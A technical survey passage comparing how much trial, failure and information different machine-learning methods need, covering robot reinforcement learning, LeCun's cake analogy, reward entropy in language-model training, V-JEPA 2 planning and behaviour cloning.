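*UniIntervene++* (2026) reports one of the strongest recent results on real robots. A robot arm learned five tasks, some of which involved precise handling or soft objects, with an average success rate of about 90%. Each task took between 29 and 131 minutes of training, or 18,000 to 82,000 interactions. But a second program took over when training was going badly, and its interventions made up 56% of all steps. People steered for under 1% of the steps, compared with 54% for HIL-SERL, an earlier method that relies on human corrections. On some tasks, the arm still couldn't make progress without a person.

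A robot that starts with some skill can also improve a good deal through practice. In *Act2Goal* (2025), a pretrained robot raised its success rate on an unfamiliar plug-insertion task from 30% to 90%. In simulation, training on both successful and failed attempts worked better than training on either alone.

Robotics researchers don't regard the problem as solved. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) found that methods of this kind needed at least 60 minutes to find a workable solution. *WorldSample* (2026) calls the cost of physical trial and error the "fundamental bottleneck" in teaching robots to handle objects this way, and says learning from scratch takes a massive number of attempts.

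### The missing failure counts

Researchers seldom publish the number of failures during training. Wu and colleagues mark the robot dog's falls as dots on a graph of a single training run but give no total. The main measures in *UniIntervene* (2026), the predecessor of *UniIntervene++*, are the final success rate and the share of steps in which a person intervened. An intervention may prevent a failure or follow one, so the number of failures can't be worked out from how often people intervened.

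*Failure-Aware RL* (2026) trained a robot arm on three tasks, including pushing a fragile object into place behind a wall without hitting the wall, and compared methods by the number of failures over 50 training attempts. It counted failures in state-action pairs, so a single long collision could count several times. The study had also steered the robot into failures by remote control beforehand, to train a network that recognises danger, and a complete count would include those failures too.

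When failures weren't counted, training time limits how many there could have been. If the robot dog had fallen every five seconds for the whole hour, it would have fallen 720 times, and it spent much of the first 25 minutes on the ground, where it could not fall. The longest run in *UniIntervene++* lasted 131 minutes, enough for fewer than 800 ten-second attempts, even if every one had failed. An estimate of thousands of failures is therefore too high for these robots, which learned without first watching thousands of hours of video.

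These are narrow tasks, though. The robot dog learned to walk in a single training area, and BBF has to start again for each new game. Short training runs on one task can't test LeCun's larger figure of a few million falls to learn to avoid the cliff in every situation. Gandhi and colleagues tested their drone in buildings that were new to it. After learning from 11,500 crashes, it still hit something every 22 metres on average in one of them.

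## Does watching tell a learner more than a reward does?

EfficientZero and BBF learned Atari games from two hours of play partly because they were trained to make predictions as well as to score points. That fits LeCun's view that an occasional reward gives a learner much less information than a video clip does, a difference he has roughly estimated.

### LeCun's cake

Researchers measure information in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit when both answers are equally likely. In *A Path Towards Human-Level AI*, the slides for an April talk, LeCun (2022) compared three training methods by the number of bits in each sample and pictured them as parts of a cake.

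| Part of the cake | Training method | What the machine predicts | Bits per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry | Reinforcement learning | An occasional reward | A few, for some samples |
| Icing | Supervised learning | A category or a few numbers that people supplied | 10 to 10,000 |
| Sponge | Self-supervised learning | Any hidden part of the data, such as future video frames | Millions |

The low end of the supervised range, 10 bits, matches ImageNet, where each label is one of 1,000 categories. If the categories are equally likely, each label carries log₂(1000) bits of information, or just under 10.

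### How much a trip past the cliff reveals

The information in a pass-or-fail outcome depends on how predictable it is. If a trip ends in a crash with probability p, the average information per trip is the entropy:

H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

When a crash and a safe trip are equally likely, the outcome of a trip provides exactly 1 bit of information. At one crash in 1,000 trips, the average falls to about 0.011 bits, so 1,000 trips provide about 11 bits, roughly as much as one ImageNet label. The crash provides about 10 of those bits, while each safe trip provides about 0.0014. As drivers improve, they therefore learn less, on average, from the outcome of each trip.

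When crashes are rarer, a learner needs more trips to collect the same amount of information, but it crashes fewer times in total. If each trip has an even chance of ending in a crash, the learner needs 1,000 trips to collect 1,000 bits and crashes about 500 times. If the chance is one in 1,000, it needs about 88,000 trips but crashes only about 88 times. So the entropy calculation supports LeCun's claim that learning from rewards takes a great many trials, but it doesn't show that most of those trials have to end in a crash.

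### What are the millions of bits about?

LeCun's slide gives no calculation for video. A colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels, with 8 bits for each of three colours, takes up 1.2 million bits, so "millions" is about the raw size of a few small frames. The entropy formula measures only what the learner could not have predicted, and most of a video frame can be predicted from the one before it. Measured with that formula, the video figure would be much lower, though surely still far above 0.011.

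Much of what remains has no bearing on driving. A learner that predicts every pixel of a cliff road also has to predict how the leaves move and where the light falls. LeCun makes this criticism himself in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (2025). His joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) compresses the future frames into an abstract description and predicts only that description, which leaves out irrelevant and unpredictable details. A JEPA would therefore discard many of the bits included in the cake slide's figure for video. What's left is plausibly still far more information than a reward provides, but the slide's figure doesn't measure that amount.

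A learner may also need very few bits to act well. In the cliff grid, the learner moves from 37 cells, with four possible moves in each. Specifying one of four moves takes 2 bits, so 74 bits are enough to write down a complete policy. A video of somebody crossing the grid could take up millions of bits and still not contain the whole policy.

In the 2025 slides, LeCun also estimates that about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes have passed through a four-year-old's optic nerves and that a large language model trains on about 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes of text. He uses the comparison to argue that AI systems need to learn from sensory data. But since the two totals are nearly equal, the large differences between what the child and the model can do must come from something other than the number of bytes, such as what the data are about.

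### Acting and watching, with much or little feedback

A car that learns by trial and error has a camera too. When it goes over the edge, it gets a penalty, footage of the skid and the drop, and a record of which way it turned the wheel. It can train by predicting that footage, as EfficientZero does with game frames. A learner that only watches can receive very little information. If it sees only an insurer's list of which trips ended in a crash, it gets 0.011 bits per trip, the same as from the reward.

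| | Only the outcome | Everything that happened |
|---|---|---|
| **The learner drives** | A reward after each trip | A reward, plus footage of its own trips |
| **Others drive** | A list of their crashes | Footage of their trips |

LeCun's cake analogy compares a reward after each trip with footage of other people's trips. These differ in who drives and in how much the learner gets to predict. The argument about bits concerns only the second difference, so it is a good reason to train on footage no matter who was driving. The reason to prefer other people's footage is that the learner doesn't have to make the trips or have the crashes.

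### One bit per attempt

Language models are a good place to test these ideas because developers train the same model in several ways. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, the model might attempt a maths problem and have its final answer checked by a program. Training then makes that attempt more likely if the answer was right and less likely if it was wrong.

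Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a post by John Schulman and his colleagues at an AI company that offers model training as a service, works out how much a model can learn from one such attempt. Each update to the model is a direction multiplied by a number. The direction is the change that would make the attempt more likely, and it depends only on the attempt. The number, called the advantage, is how much better the attempt scored than other attempts at the same problem. Only the advantage depends on the reward, so

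I(G; R) ≤ H(A)

Here I(G; R) is the information that the update G carries about R, the rule for rewarding answers, and H(A) is the entropy of the advantage A. With right-or-wrong scoring, H(A) is about one bit per attempt, however long the attempt is. Ordinary text carries about one bit per token for a trained model. Since an attempt can be thousands of tokens long, reinforcement learning provides roughly 1,000 times less information per token than ordinary text does.

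The post tests a consequence of this calculation. If rewards carry so little information, a model should need very little room to store what it learns from them. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves a model's own parameters fixed and trains a small add-on. Thinking Machines trained Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, that makes about 320,000 bits. Training an add-on with only 3 million parameters worked as well as training the whole model. In supervised training on large datasets, small add-ons ran out of room and learned more slowly. These results fit the calculation but don't prove that each attempt supplies one bit.

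The same arithmetic gives 5.3 million bits for the whole training of R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek taught to reason by reinforcement learning. Between four and five small video frames have the same raw size. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 had room for about 3 bits for each of its roughly 10 trillion training tokens. These are rough figures for different models, but they put the capacity for pretraining at more than five million times the information from rewards, a ratio at least as large as the one in LeCun's cake analogy.

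Thinking Machines adds that the limit of one bit per attempt applies to this family of algorithms and may not apply to reinforcement learning in general. A learner that also builds a world model by predicting what it will observe could learn much more from each attempt.

### Why a few bits can be enough

Reinforcement learning often takes a language model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance within hundreds or thousands of training steps, and sometimes produces large gains in ten. If only the amount of information mattered, it should hardly improve the model at all. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that replies to the argument from bits, suggests that the relevance of the information also matters. Predicting text yields many bits, but most concern words that don't affect whether the model succeeds, so they are noise for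 the task. A pass-or-fail score is more relevant because the roughly one bit it yields is entirely about the task.

The post says that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works worse than reinforcement learning, even though imitation gives the model feedback on every token and reinforcement learning gives it only one score per attempt. This is the post's best evidence that more bits don't always mean more learning. However, the post reports it as general experience in the field, without an experiment of its own, and describes its own reasoning as speculative.

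The post also concedes a good deal to LeCun. Reinforcement learning works on language models because pretraining has already taught them most of what they need, so rewards only have to make small adjustments. Without pretraining, a model would have to learn everything from rewards, which isn't possible for something as complicated as a language. The post says this lack of pretraining is why older systems learned Atari games so slowly.

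The entropy formula gives the same result. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts gets 0.011 bits per attempt, the same as the driver on the cliff road, and a model that never solves it gets nothing. Pretraining raises the success rate enough that the rewards carry more information. The rewards are still useful because pretraining alone doesn't single out the task the developer cares about.

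### A mark for every token

Developers can also give a model detailed feedback on its own attempts. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes a method in which a student model attempts a problem and a stronger teacher model grades each token. "On-policy" means that the student learns from its own attempts, and "distillation" means training one model to match another. The grade for a token is

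log P(token | teacher) − log P(token | student)

where P is the probability that each model gives to the token after the same preceding text. The grade is negative when the student was more likely than the teacher to write that token.

In one example, a question asks how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan, and the student treats it as pure arithmetic and doesn't account for the ice melting. The teacher gives bad grades to the tokens that begin the mistaken lines of reasoning. It doesn't penalise the final answer, because that follows predictably from the reasoning. A reward at the end would have penalised every part of the attempt equally. If a driver braked too late on ice, grades like these would penalise the late braking, not the skid that followed.

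Thinking Machines ran an experiment that kept the student's own attempts and changed only the kind of feedback. It first trained one of Alibaba's open Qwen models on maths problems by reinforcement learning, then used the trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 training steps, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. Because the copy could also learn from shorter attempts and fewer of them per step, it needed 50 to 100 times less computation in total.

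That saving applies only to the copy, because the teacher first had to learn its skill through reinforcement learning. The post suggests that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation for search, trying strategies until one works. Once another learner has found a strategy, detailed feedback passes it on with little computation. To teach driving beside a cliff, the method would need a teacher that already knew how to drive there and could judge any position the learner got into.

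The post also compares learning from a teacher's attempts with learning from the student's own, with detailed feedback in both cases. The student model started at 60% on AIME 2024, a set of contest maths problems. By extrapolation from smaller runs, it would need to imitate about 2 million of the teacher's written solutions to reach 70%. When the teacher graded the student's own attempts instead, the student reached 70% with less computation than imitation would need. It took 9 times less if the teacher's solutions already exist, and about 30 times less if the developer has to generate them.

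The post estimates that reinforcement learning, which gives the model one reward per attempt, would need about as much computation to reach a similar score as imitating the 2 million solutions in full detail. By this estimate, on-policy distillation, which gives the model detailed feedback on its own attempts, needs much less than either. The estimate rests partly on figures from Alibaba's Qwen team, which reported 67.6% on the same problems after 17,920 hours of graphics-processor time on reinforcement learning, and 74.4% after 1,800 hours of on-policy distillation.

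*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the Thinking Machines result as independent confirmation of Qwen's. However, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues caution in the Apple study *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* that it is still unclear when token-by-token feedback helps and when it does harm.

### Predicting what the computer will do

*Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) is the closest language-model test of LeCun's argument. The agents in the study operate a computer by typing commands into a terminal and reading what it prints. Developers usually begin by training such an agent on recordings of a stronger model at work. The agent learns to predict the commands but only reads the computer's responses. Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of recordings but trained the agent to predict the responses too.

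They used 50,000 recordings, in which the responses made up about 45% of the text. Predicting the responses therefore nearly doubled the number of tokens the agent learned from, without any new data. They then trained every agent with the same reinforcement learning, using a pass-or-fail score on 2,392 other tasks, and tested the agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 16 attempts at each. The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded and the share of tasks that an agent solved at least once in 16 attempts.

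| Model size | What it learned to predict | One attempt: before → after reinforcement learning | Sixteen attempts: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | Commands only | 4.5% → 5.6% | 16.9% → 18.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | Commands and responses | 4.4% → 7.2% | 18.0% → 19.1% |
| 8 billion parameters | Commands only | 9.2% → 12.3% | 24.7% → 23.6% |
| 8 billion parameters | Commands and responses | 7.9% → 11.0% | 22.5% → 27.0% |

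Predicting the responses brought little or no benefit until the agents began to act during reinforcement learning. The smaller model then did better on both measures than the version that had learned only commands. The larger model still did worse on a single attempt, but over 16 attempts it solved 24 tasks, compared with 21 for the commands-only version. On 225 code-editing tasks unlike anything in the training, the smaller model succeeded on 13.9% of single attempts after reinforcement learning, compared with 9.7% for the commands-only version.

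Zhang and colleagues suggest that training a model on commands alone makes it forget what commands do. Their commands-only agents became worse than the original model at predicting the terminal's responses. Agents trained to predict both commands and responses retained a wider range of plausible commands, so more options were available during reinforcement learning.

The differences are small, and a gap of three tasks out of 89 could be partly luck. The paper's error margins cover chance variation between attempts at the test, but not between training runs. One of its controls also complicates the explanation. When the researchers replaced the responses with computer logs unrelated to the commands, the larger model's single-attempt score before reinforcement learning was 7.9%, the same as with the real responses. They don't report results for that version after reinforcement learning, so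 it's unclear how much of the later benefit came from learning what commands do. But when they used real responses from other recordings, the score fell to 3.7%, so plausible but wrong responses did hurt performance.

An agent can also predict responses while it acts. Zhang and colleagues' ECHO method adds this prediction task to reinforcement learning. For the larger commands-only model, ECHO raised the 16-attempt score from 23.6% to 25.8% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, but lowered the single-attempt score from 12.3% to 9.6%. The added prediction helped the agent find a solution eventually but made it less reliable on any one try, which would be a poor tradeoff where a single failure could do serious harm.

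The researchers also trained one version of the larger model to predict only the responses, so it came closest of the models in the study to learning from observation alone. It solved none of the 89 tasks.

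## How does a system learn from video, and what does that save?

A system that has learned to predict video still needs a way to choose actions. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes, LeCun and colleagues at Meta added one in a separate stage. They first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video with no record of anyone's actions, then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to teach a second network what a robot's actions do.

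### Filling in missing pieces of video

The training program cuts each clip into small blocks, 16 pixels high, 16 pixels wide and two frames deep, and hides some of them. A 16-frame clip of 256 by 256 pixels makes 2,048 blocks. An encoder, a network with up to 1 billion parameters, turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers called representations. A smaller network, the predictor, then estimates the representations of the hidden blocks. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the error

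‖ P(m, E(x)) − Ē(y) ‖₁

In this formula, x is the clip with some blocks hidden, y is the full clip, and m marks where the hidden blocks belong. E is the encoder and P is the predictor. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and target numbers, for the hidden blocks only.

The target is also the output of an encoder, so if the encoder gave every clip the same numbers, the predictor would always be right and the representations would be useless. To prevent this collapse, the researchers compute the target with Ē, a copy of the encoder whose parameters are a running average of the encoder's own. They don't use the error to adjust the copy directly.

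The trained encoder carries information about what is likely to happen next. With a small network added on top, it could predict from a kitchen video which of 3,568 possible actions the person would do one second later. Its top five predictions included the right action about 40% of the time, averaged over the kinds of action, compared with 28% for the best earlier system. Its accuracy fell for predictions further ahead.

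### Adding the robot's actions

The researchers then froze the encoder (stopped adjusting it) and trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters. They used about 23,000 recordings, at four frames per second, from Droid, a public collection in which people steer a robot arm by remote control. Each action is seven numbers that give the change in the robot hand's position (three numbers), orientation (three) and grip (one) from one frame to the next.

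The new predictor learns by reducing the sum of two errors:

(1/15) · Σ ‖ P(a₁…aₖ, s₁…sₖ, z₁…zₖ) − zₖ₊₁ ‖₁ + ‖ P(a₁, a₂; s₁, z₁) − z₃ ‖₁

The sum runs over k from 1 to 15, where zₖ is the encoder's representation of frame k, sₖ is the position and grip of the robot's hand, and aₖ is the action. The error on the left measures predictions one frame ahead, each based on real frames. The error on the right measures predictions two frames ahead, for which the predictor uses its own first prediction as input. The predictor needs this training because a planner has no real frames from the future, so any mistake in one prediction carries over into the next.

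The recordings came with no rewards, and the training ignored whether each attempt had succeeded. The failed attempts were useful too, because a missed grasp also shows what an action leads to. So the system learned partly from other robots' failures, although it did not fail while learning.

### Choosing an action

To give the robot a task, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The planner looks for the actions a₁…a_T that minimise

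‖ P(a₁…a_T; sₖ, zₖ) − z_g ‖₁

where z_g is the representation of the photograph. In words, it looks for actions whose predicted result resembles the goal.

The program searches for an action using the cross-entropy method. It draws many candidate actions at random from a bell curve, predicts the result of each, and keeps the best few. It then shifts and narrows the curve to fit those few and draws again. After several rounds, the robot carries out the action at the centre of the curve, takes a new picture, and the search starts over. In a timed comparison, the program drew 800 candidates in each of ten rounds. Those 8,000 predictions took 16 seconds for each movement, long enough for a car at 50 kilometres per hour to travel over 200 metres.

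The researchers limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because the recordings contained few larger ones. In the timed comparison, the planner also looked only one action ahead, so it couldn't predict the end of a ten-step skid.

The formula measures only how much the predicted ending differs from the goal photograph, and has no term for harm along the way. A planner using it beside a cliff would reject a fall only if the view after the fall looked less like the photograph than the views after other actions did.

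### The robot tests

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC, the version of the system that includes actions, on robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid. They collected no training data in either laboratory. Each figure in the table is a success rate over ten trials, with the object or the arm starting in different positions.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 1 / lab 2 | Octo, lab 1 / lab 2 | Cosmos, lab 2 |
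|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 70% / 60% | 20% / 10% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 30% / 20% | 0% / 0% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 90% / 60% | 20% / 10% | not reported |
| Move while holding a box | 80% / 70% | 70% / 70% | not reported |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% / 80% | 20% / 10% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 80% / 50% | 10% / 10% | 0% |

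Octo is an imitation learner that had already trained on more than a million robot recordings before the researchers trained it further on all of Droid. Cosmos is a video generator that had trained on 20 million hours of video, and the researchers adapted it to predict the results of robot actions. It needed four minutes to choose each action, even with a tenth as many candidates per round as V-JEPA 2-AC, so the 18 steps of picking up and placing an object took over an hour. V-JEPA 2-AC needs about five minutes for the same steps.

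With only ten trials, eight successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 45% to 97%. V-JEPA 2-AC's lead over Octo on the cup tasks is still too large and consistent to be luck, but the comparison doesn't show what caused it, because Octo copies actions whereas V-JEPA 2-AC plans, and the two also trained on different data. Cosmos was trained on far more video than V-JEPA 2 and did worse on most tasks, so the amount of video can't have decided the result.

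The system also needed help from people. For picking and placing, they supplied two extra photographs, called sub-goals, showing the object in the robot's grip and then near its destination. The program switched from one photograph to the next after a fixed number of steps. The camera's position mattered because the system has to infer from the image which way the arm will move, so the researchers tried several positions by hand until one worked.

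The arms in the two laboratories needed no interactions of their own to learn. But the recordings contain up to 890,000 steps by other arms, about 12 times as many as the robot dog needed to learn to walk by trial and error, though the dog learned only one skill in one place. The system also learned from a million hours of video, or 250 years of a child's waking life at LeCun's rate. The worst likely outcome in the tests was a missed or dropped object, so they provide little evidence about whether the planner would stay away from an edge.

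### Longer plans and a better measure of progress

Later studies have looked at why such planners fail. In *Slot-JEPA*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 108 robot-arm tasks. A planner based on V-JEPA 2.1, the next version of Meta's encoder, solved 38 of them (35.2%) and failed all 30 tasks that involved placing an object. Their own system, Slot-JEPA, solved 93 (86.1%), even though they gave the V-JEPA 2.1 planner an advantage by supplying the target's true position until the robot's hand was within 30 centimetres of it.

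Slot-JEPA starts from the same encoder, so the video training was not the main obstacle. Wen and colleagues attribute part of the failure to the way the planner measures distance to the goal. V-JEPA compares the predicted and desired scenes patch by patch, so moving a misplaced cup halfway to its target may not improve the match. Slot-JEPA groups patches into objects and calculates how far each object still has to move. In the benchmark, its distance measure correlated at about 0.8 to 0.9 with the hand's true distance from its goal, compared with 0.35 to 0.53 for V-JEPA 2.1. These figures came from real observations, so they don't depend on the quality of the predictions.

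Replacing only the predictor raised the V-JEPA 2.1 planner's success rate to 58.3%. The new predictor can look up relevant moments from the whole attempt so far, not just the most recent frames.

Meta's own follow-up tested how much larger models and more robot data would help. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on top of a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder. Their data included 6,692 hours of recordings with actions, over 100 times as much as V-JEPA 2-AC had. The prediction error fell along a predictable curve:

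L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ·ln C)

C is the amount of computation used in training, E is the error that would remain however much computation the researchers added, and A, α and γ are constants they fitted to the results. A curve fitted to models with up to 2 billion parameters closely predicted the error of the 4-billion and 8-billion models. But with the original training method, the error was already close to E.

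In simulated kitchens, the robot gained abilities one after another as training computation increased. It could reach a position after about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training and move while holding an object after about 3 × 10²⁰. Getting around an obstacle took about 10²¹, and pushing an object towards a target took about 10²². The obstacle task is the most like the cliff, since heading straight for the goal doesn't work. Smaller models left the hand stuck on the wrong side. Larger models improved clearly only after the researchers trained them to predict ten steps ahead instead of two.

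RoboJEPA is given a single photograph of the final result and no sub-goals. On a real arm, its largest model succeeded in 67% of attempts to grasp an object, 50% of attempts to lift one and 27% of attempts to pick one up and place it. V-JEPA 2-AC did much better on the last task, but it had sub-goals and was tested differently, so the gap can't all be attributed to the sub-goals. A robot model called π0.5, which follows written instructions, did best on pick-and-place, at 53%, but succeeded in only 5% of attempts at grasping and none at lifting.

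A planner can also generate its own sub-goals. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) uses several world models stacked in levels, each predicting twice as far ahead per step as the one below it. The top model makes a rough plan, and its first predicted state becomes a sub-goal for the model underneath. The lowest model chooses the movements. In a simulated maze with a four-legged robot, three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73% while using less computation to plan. Four levels reached 63%. On a block-pushing task, three levels performed badly, probably because the recordings were too short to train the upper level well. The researchers also compared H-JEPA's planned paths with those of human operators in real robot recordings from Droid, but they did not test it by running a robot.

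### Driving towards a photograph

LeCun's example concerns a car, and he co-wrote a study that applies this kind of planning to driving. In *AD-E2E-JEPA*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on front-camera images and the paths human drivers took. The model learns to predict what the camera will show if the car follows a given path. Its frozen encoder, DINOv3, learned from still images, so the study tests planning with a world model but not the value of watching video.

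The planner has a list of 256 or 8,192 possible paths. It predicts the final camera view for each and picks the path whose view best matches the goal. The goal is the image the car's camera recorded a few moments later, when a human was driving. This image shows where the human ended up, which is information a car driving itself would not have in advance.

On average, the goal was 20 metres away, and the chosen path ended 4.0 metres from it with 256 candidates and 2.8 metres from it with 8,192. Both errors are large compared with a traffic lane, which is about three metres wide. But planning with 256 candidates takes only 0.8 seconds, about a hundredth of the time earlier systems of similar accuracy needed.

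Zhu and colleagues scored the paths on NAVSIM, a benchmark that checks planned paths against recorded traffic scenes. *FlowDrive* (2025) lists the nine parts of its score. Four of them penalise collisions that are the car's fault, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction, and disobeying traffic lights. The other parts cover progress, time to collision, lane keeping and two measures of comfort. The benchmark combines them as

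score = (product of the four safety terms) × (weighted average of the rest)

A safety term of zero therefore wipes out the whole score, however smooth the drive.

| Candidate paths | Without the safety terms | With the safety terms |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 84.1 | 67.3 |
| 8,192 | 86.5 | 72.9 |

If every violation reduced a path's score to zero, these drops would mean that roughly one path in five was unsafe with 256 candidates and one in six with 8,192. Zhu and colleagues point out that the planner does not explicitly optimise for safety. Like V-JEPA 2-AC, it only compares final images, so a path that cuts across a verge and ends in the right place can score as well as one that stays on the road.

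Systems trained specifically to drive lose much less. *Auto-JEPA* (2026) scores 85.6 with the safety terms included, or 89.1 with the benchmark's updated scoring program, and gets 98.7 out of 100 for staying in the drivable area. It receives a route command instead of a picture of the future. Zhu and colleagues also found that an imitation learner using part of their world model scored 85.4, compared with 80.2 when that part had random parameters.

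### The same learner, with and without video

None of these planners learns by trial and error, so their results don't show how many trials video can save.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Temporal Correlations*, tested how learning from video affects later trial-and-error learning. Their system first learned to predict video from Something-Something, a dataset of short clips of people handling everyday objects. The clips contain no record of actions. The researchers then added a part that predicts the results of the system's own actions, and trained the whole system by trial and error on simulated tasks. A copy that skipped the video stage learned more slowly and performed worse at the end of training.

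In a separate test, the video-trained system drove a simulated car along a highway. Its reward increased with distance and decreased with collisions. It learned faster than DreamerV2 and DreamerV3, two versions of the robot dog's algorithm that start without video training. It also reached a considerably higher score in wet conditions at sunset. So clips of hands moving objects seem to have helped the system learn to drive, although the learners also differed in design, which could account for some of its lead.

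Wang and colleagues present these results as learning curves and don't state how many interactions the video saved. They also don't count collisions separately from distance, so the driving curves don't show whether the video reduced crashes.

Earlier studies leave the same gap. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Free Pre-Training from Videos* (2022) introduced APV, which learned from videos of simulated robot arms and then practised six tasks in a different simulator. It learned faster than DreamerV2 on all six, but it also received a bonus for exploring, so the videos weren't the only difference. *Pre-trained Visual Dynamics Representations for Efficient Policy Learning* (2024) tested a learner on 12 tasks from the same simulator, where it did better than a copy that skipped the video stage.

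The clearest figure for what video saves comes from imitation learning. *mimic-video* (2025) compared a robot controller trained on top of a video model with one trained on top of a model of images and text. The video-based controller matched the other's best success rate with 10% of the demonstrations. With one demonstration per task, 2% of the data, it still succeeded 77% of the time. The system it was compared with had also learned from a great deal of other data, and the saving in demonstrations can't be converted into a number of trials or crashes.

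*XPACE* (2026) trained copies of a robot model on none, an eighth, a quarter, half or all of a video collection, then gave each copy identical training on demonstrations. The copies that had seen any of the collection predicted the demonstrator's actions better than the copy that had seen none. Even that copy started from a model already trained on other video, so the experiment measures the benefit of adding more video rather than of using video at all.

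### Where video added little

Past a certain point, more video brings only small improvements. When Assran and colleagues increased their collection from 2 million to 22 million videos, the encoder's average accuracy on six recognition tasks rose by 1.0 percentage point. Filtering a large collection of YouTube videos for relevance raised average accuracy by 1.4 points.

How useful video is also depends on what the system has to detect. Wang and colleagues argue that systems that predict pixels focus on whatever fills most of the image. In a street scene, that means buildings, while a pedestrian takes up only a few pixels. The edge of a cliff road could also be just a thin line. Their method is meant to correct this by treating fast-moving, slow-moving and static parts of the scene separately. *Local Motion Matters* (2026) makes the related criticism that earlier methods model the movement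 of the whole image at once.

Training an encoder on video doesn't always make it better for planning. Wen and colleagues compared several world models on simple two-dimensional tasks, with 50 attempts at each. LeWM learns only from recordings of the task. DINO-WM uses an encoder trained on still images, and V-JEPA 2.1 uses one trained largely on video.

| Task | LeWM: no earlier training | DINO-WM: still images | V-JEPA 2.1: video |
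|---|---|---|---|
| Pass through a doorway | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Follow a corridor | 98% | 100% | 94% |
| Push a T-shaped block | 88% | 74% | 58% |
| Doorway, new layouts | 52% | 82% | 50% |
| Corridor, new layouts | 88% | 86% | 86% |
| Push objects of new shapes | 30% | 28% | 46% |

V-JEPA 2.1 beat LeWM only on the task with objects of new shapes, where broad experience ought to help. LeWM did better or about as well on the other five tasks without training on any other video. But the scenes in these tasks are far simpler than a road. In the driving study, AD-E2E-JEPA beat LeWM by 23.7 points, though the two also differ in how much detail they keep from each image. Zhu and colleagues chose DINOv3 as their encoder partly because it had done better at planning than V-JEPA 2 in an earlier comparison.

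A system that learns to predict varied scenes can end up ignoring the thing it controls. When the H-JEPA researchers trained their basic model on Droid, where the room, lighting and objects change from one recording to the next, it learned to represent the scenery, which is easy to predict, and left out the moving arm. Its plans were no better than keeping the arm still. The researchers fixed this by also training the model to infer which action led from each state to the next.

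## What does copying skilled behaviour teach about danger?

A learner that copies a good driver can stay on the road without ever having left it. Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. Given N recorded pairs of a situation sᵢ and the action aᵢ that a skilled driver took there, it adjusts the policy π to minimise

−(1/N) · Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability the policy assigns to the driver's action. The learner doesn't act during training, so its interaction and failure counts are both zero. The driver doesn't need to crash either.

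No method can fail fewer times than that. But the copy stays away from the edge only because the driver did. Its training data contain nothing about what happens closer to the edge, which becomes a problem as soon as the copy makes a mistake.

### What a perfect teacher could save

In *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017) constructed a problem in which imitation provably needs exponentially fewer samples than trial and error. The problem is like a road that keeps forking, with a penalty only at the end. After 20 forks there are about a million possible ends. A trial-and-error learner can find out the penalty at an end only by going there, and it may need more than one visit because the penalties vary by chance.

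The imitation learner has a teacher who knows how much loss would follow from either turn if the learner drove perfectly afterwards. The teacher's answer at the first fork rules out half the ends, and each later answer rules out half the rest, so 20 answers are enough to find the best end. Over N attempts, the extra loss of any trial-and-error learner grows at least in proportion to √(S·N), where S is the number of forks and ends on the road. The taught learner's extra loss stays within a constant multiple of ln S, and ln S is about 15 for this road.

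This proof doesn't apply to behaviour cloning because it assumes an optimal teacher who can evaluate any action, including actions no good driver would take. A recording shows that the driver steered left, but not how steering right would have turned out. The advantage is also smaller in general. For ordinary problems with S states, A actions and H steps, Sun and colleagues put the gap between the best guarantees at a factor of roughly √(H·A·S).

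On this road, a recording would do just as well, because a driver who heads for the best end shows all 20 correct turns in one trip. But if a system that copies the driver takes one wrong turn, it has nothing to copy, because the recording doesn't show that part of the road.

### How small errors add up

ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer a van in the late 1980s by copying a human driver, had this problem on real roads. The driver never strayed far from the correct path, so the network had no examples of how to get back to it.

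A short calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the copy chooses a wrong action with probability e in situations like those in the recordings, and a drive lasts T steps. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the copy somewhere unfamiliar, and all its later actions are wrong too. The first mistake happens at step t with probability at most e, and spoils that step and all T − t steps after it. Adding up the possibilities gives

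e·T + e·(T − 1) + … + e·1 = e·T(T + 1)/2

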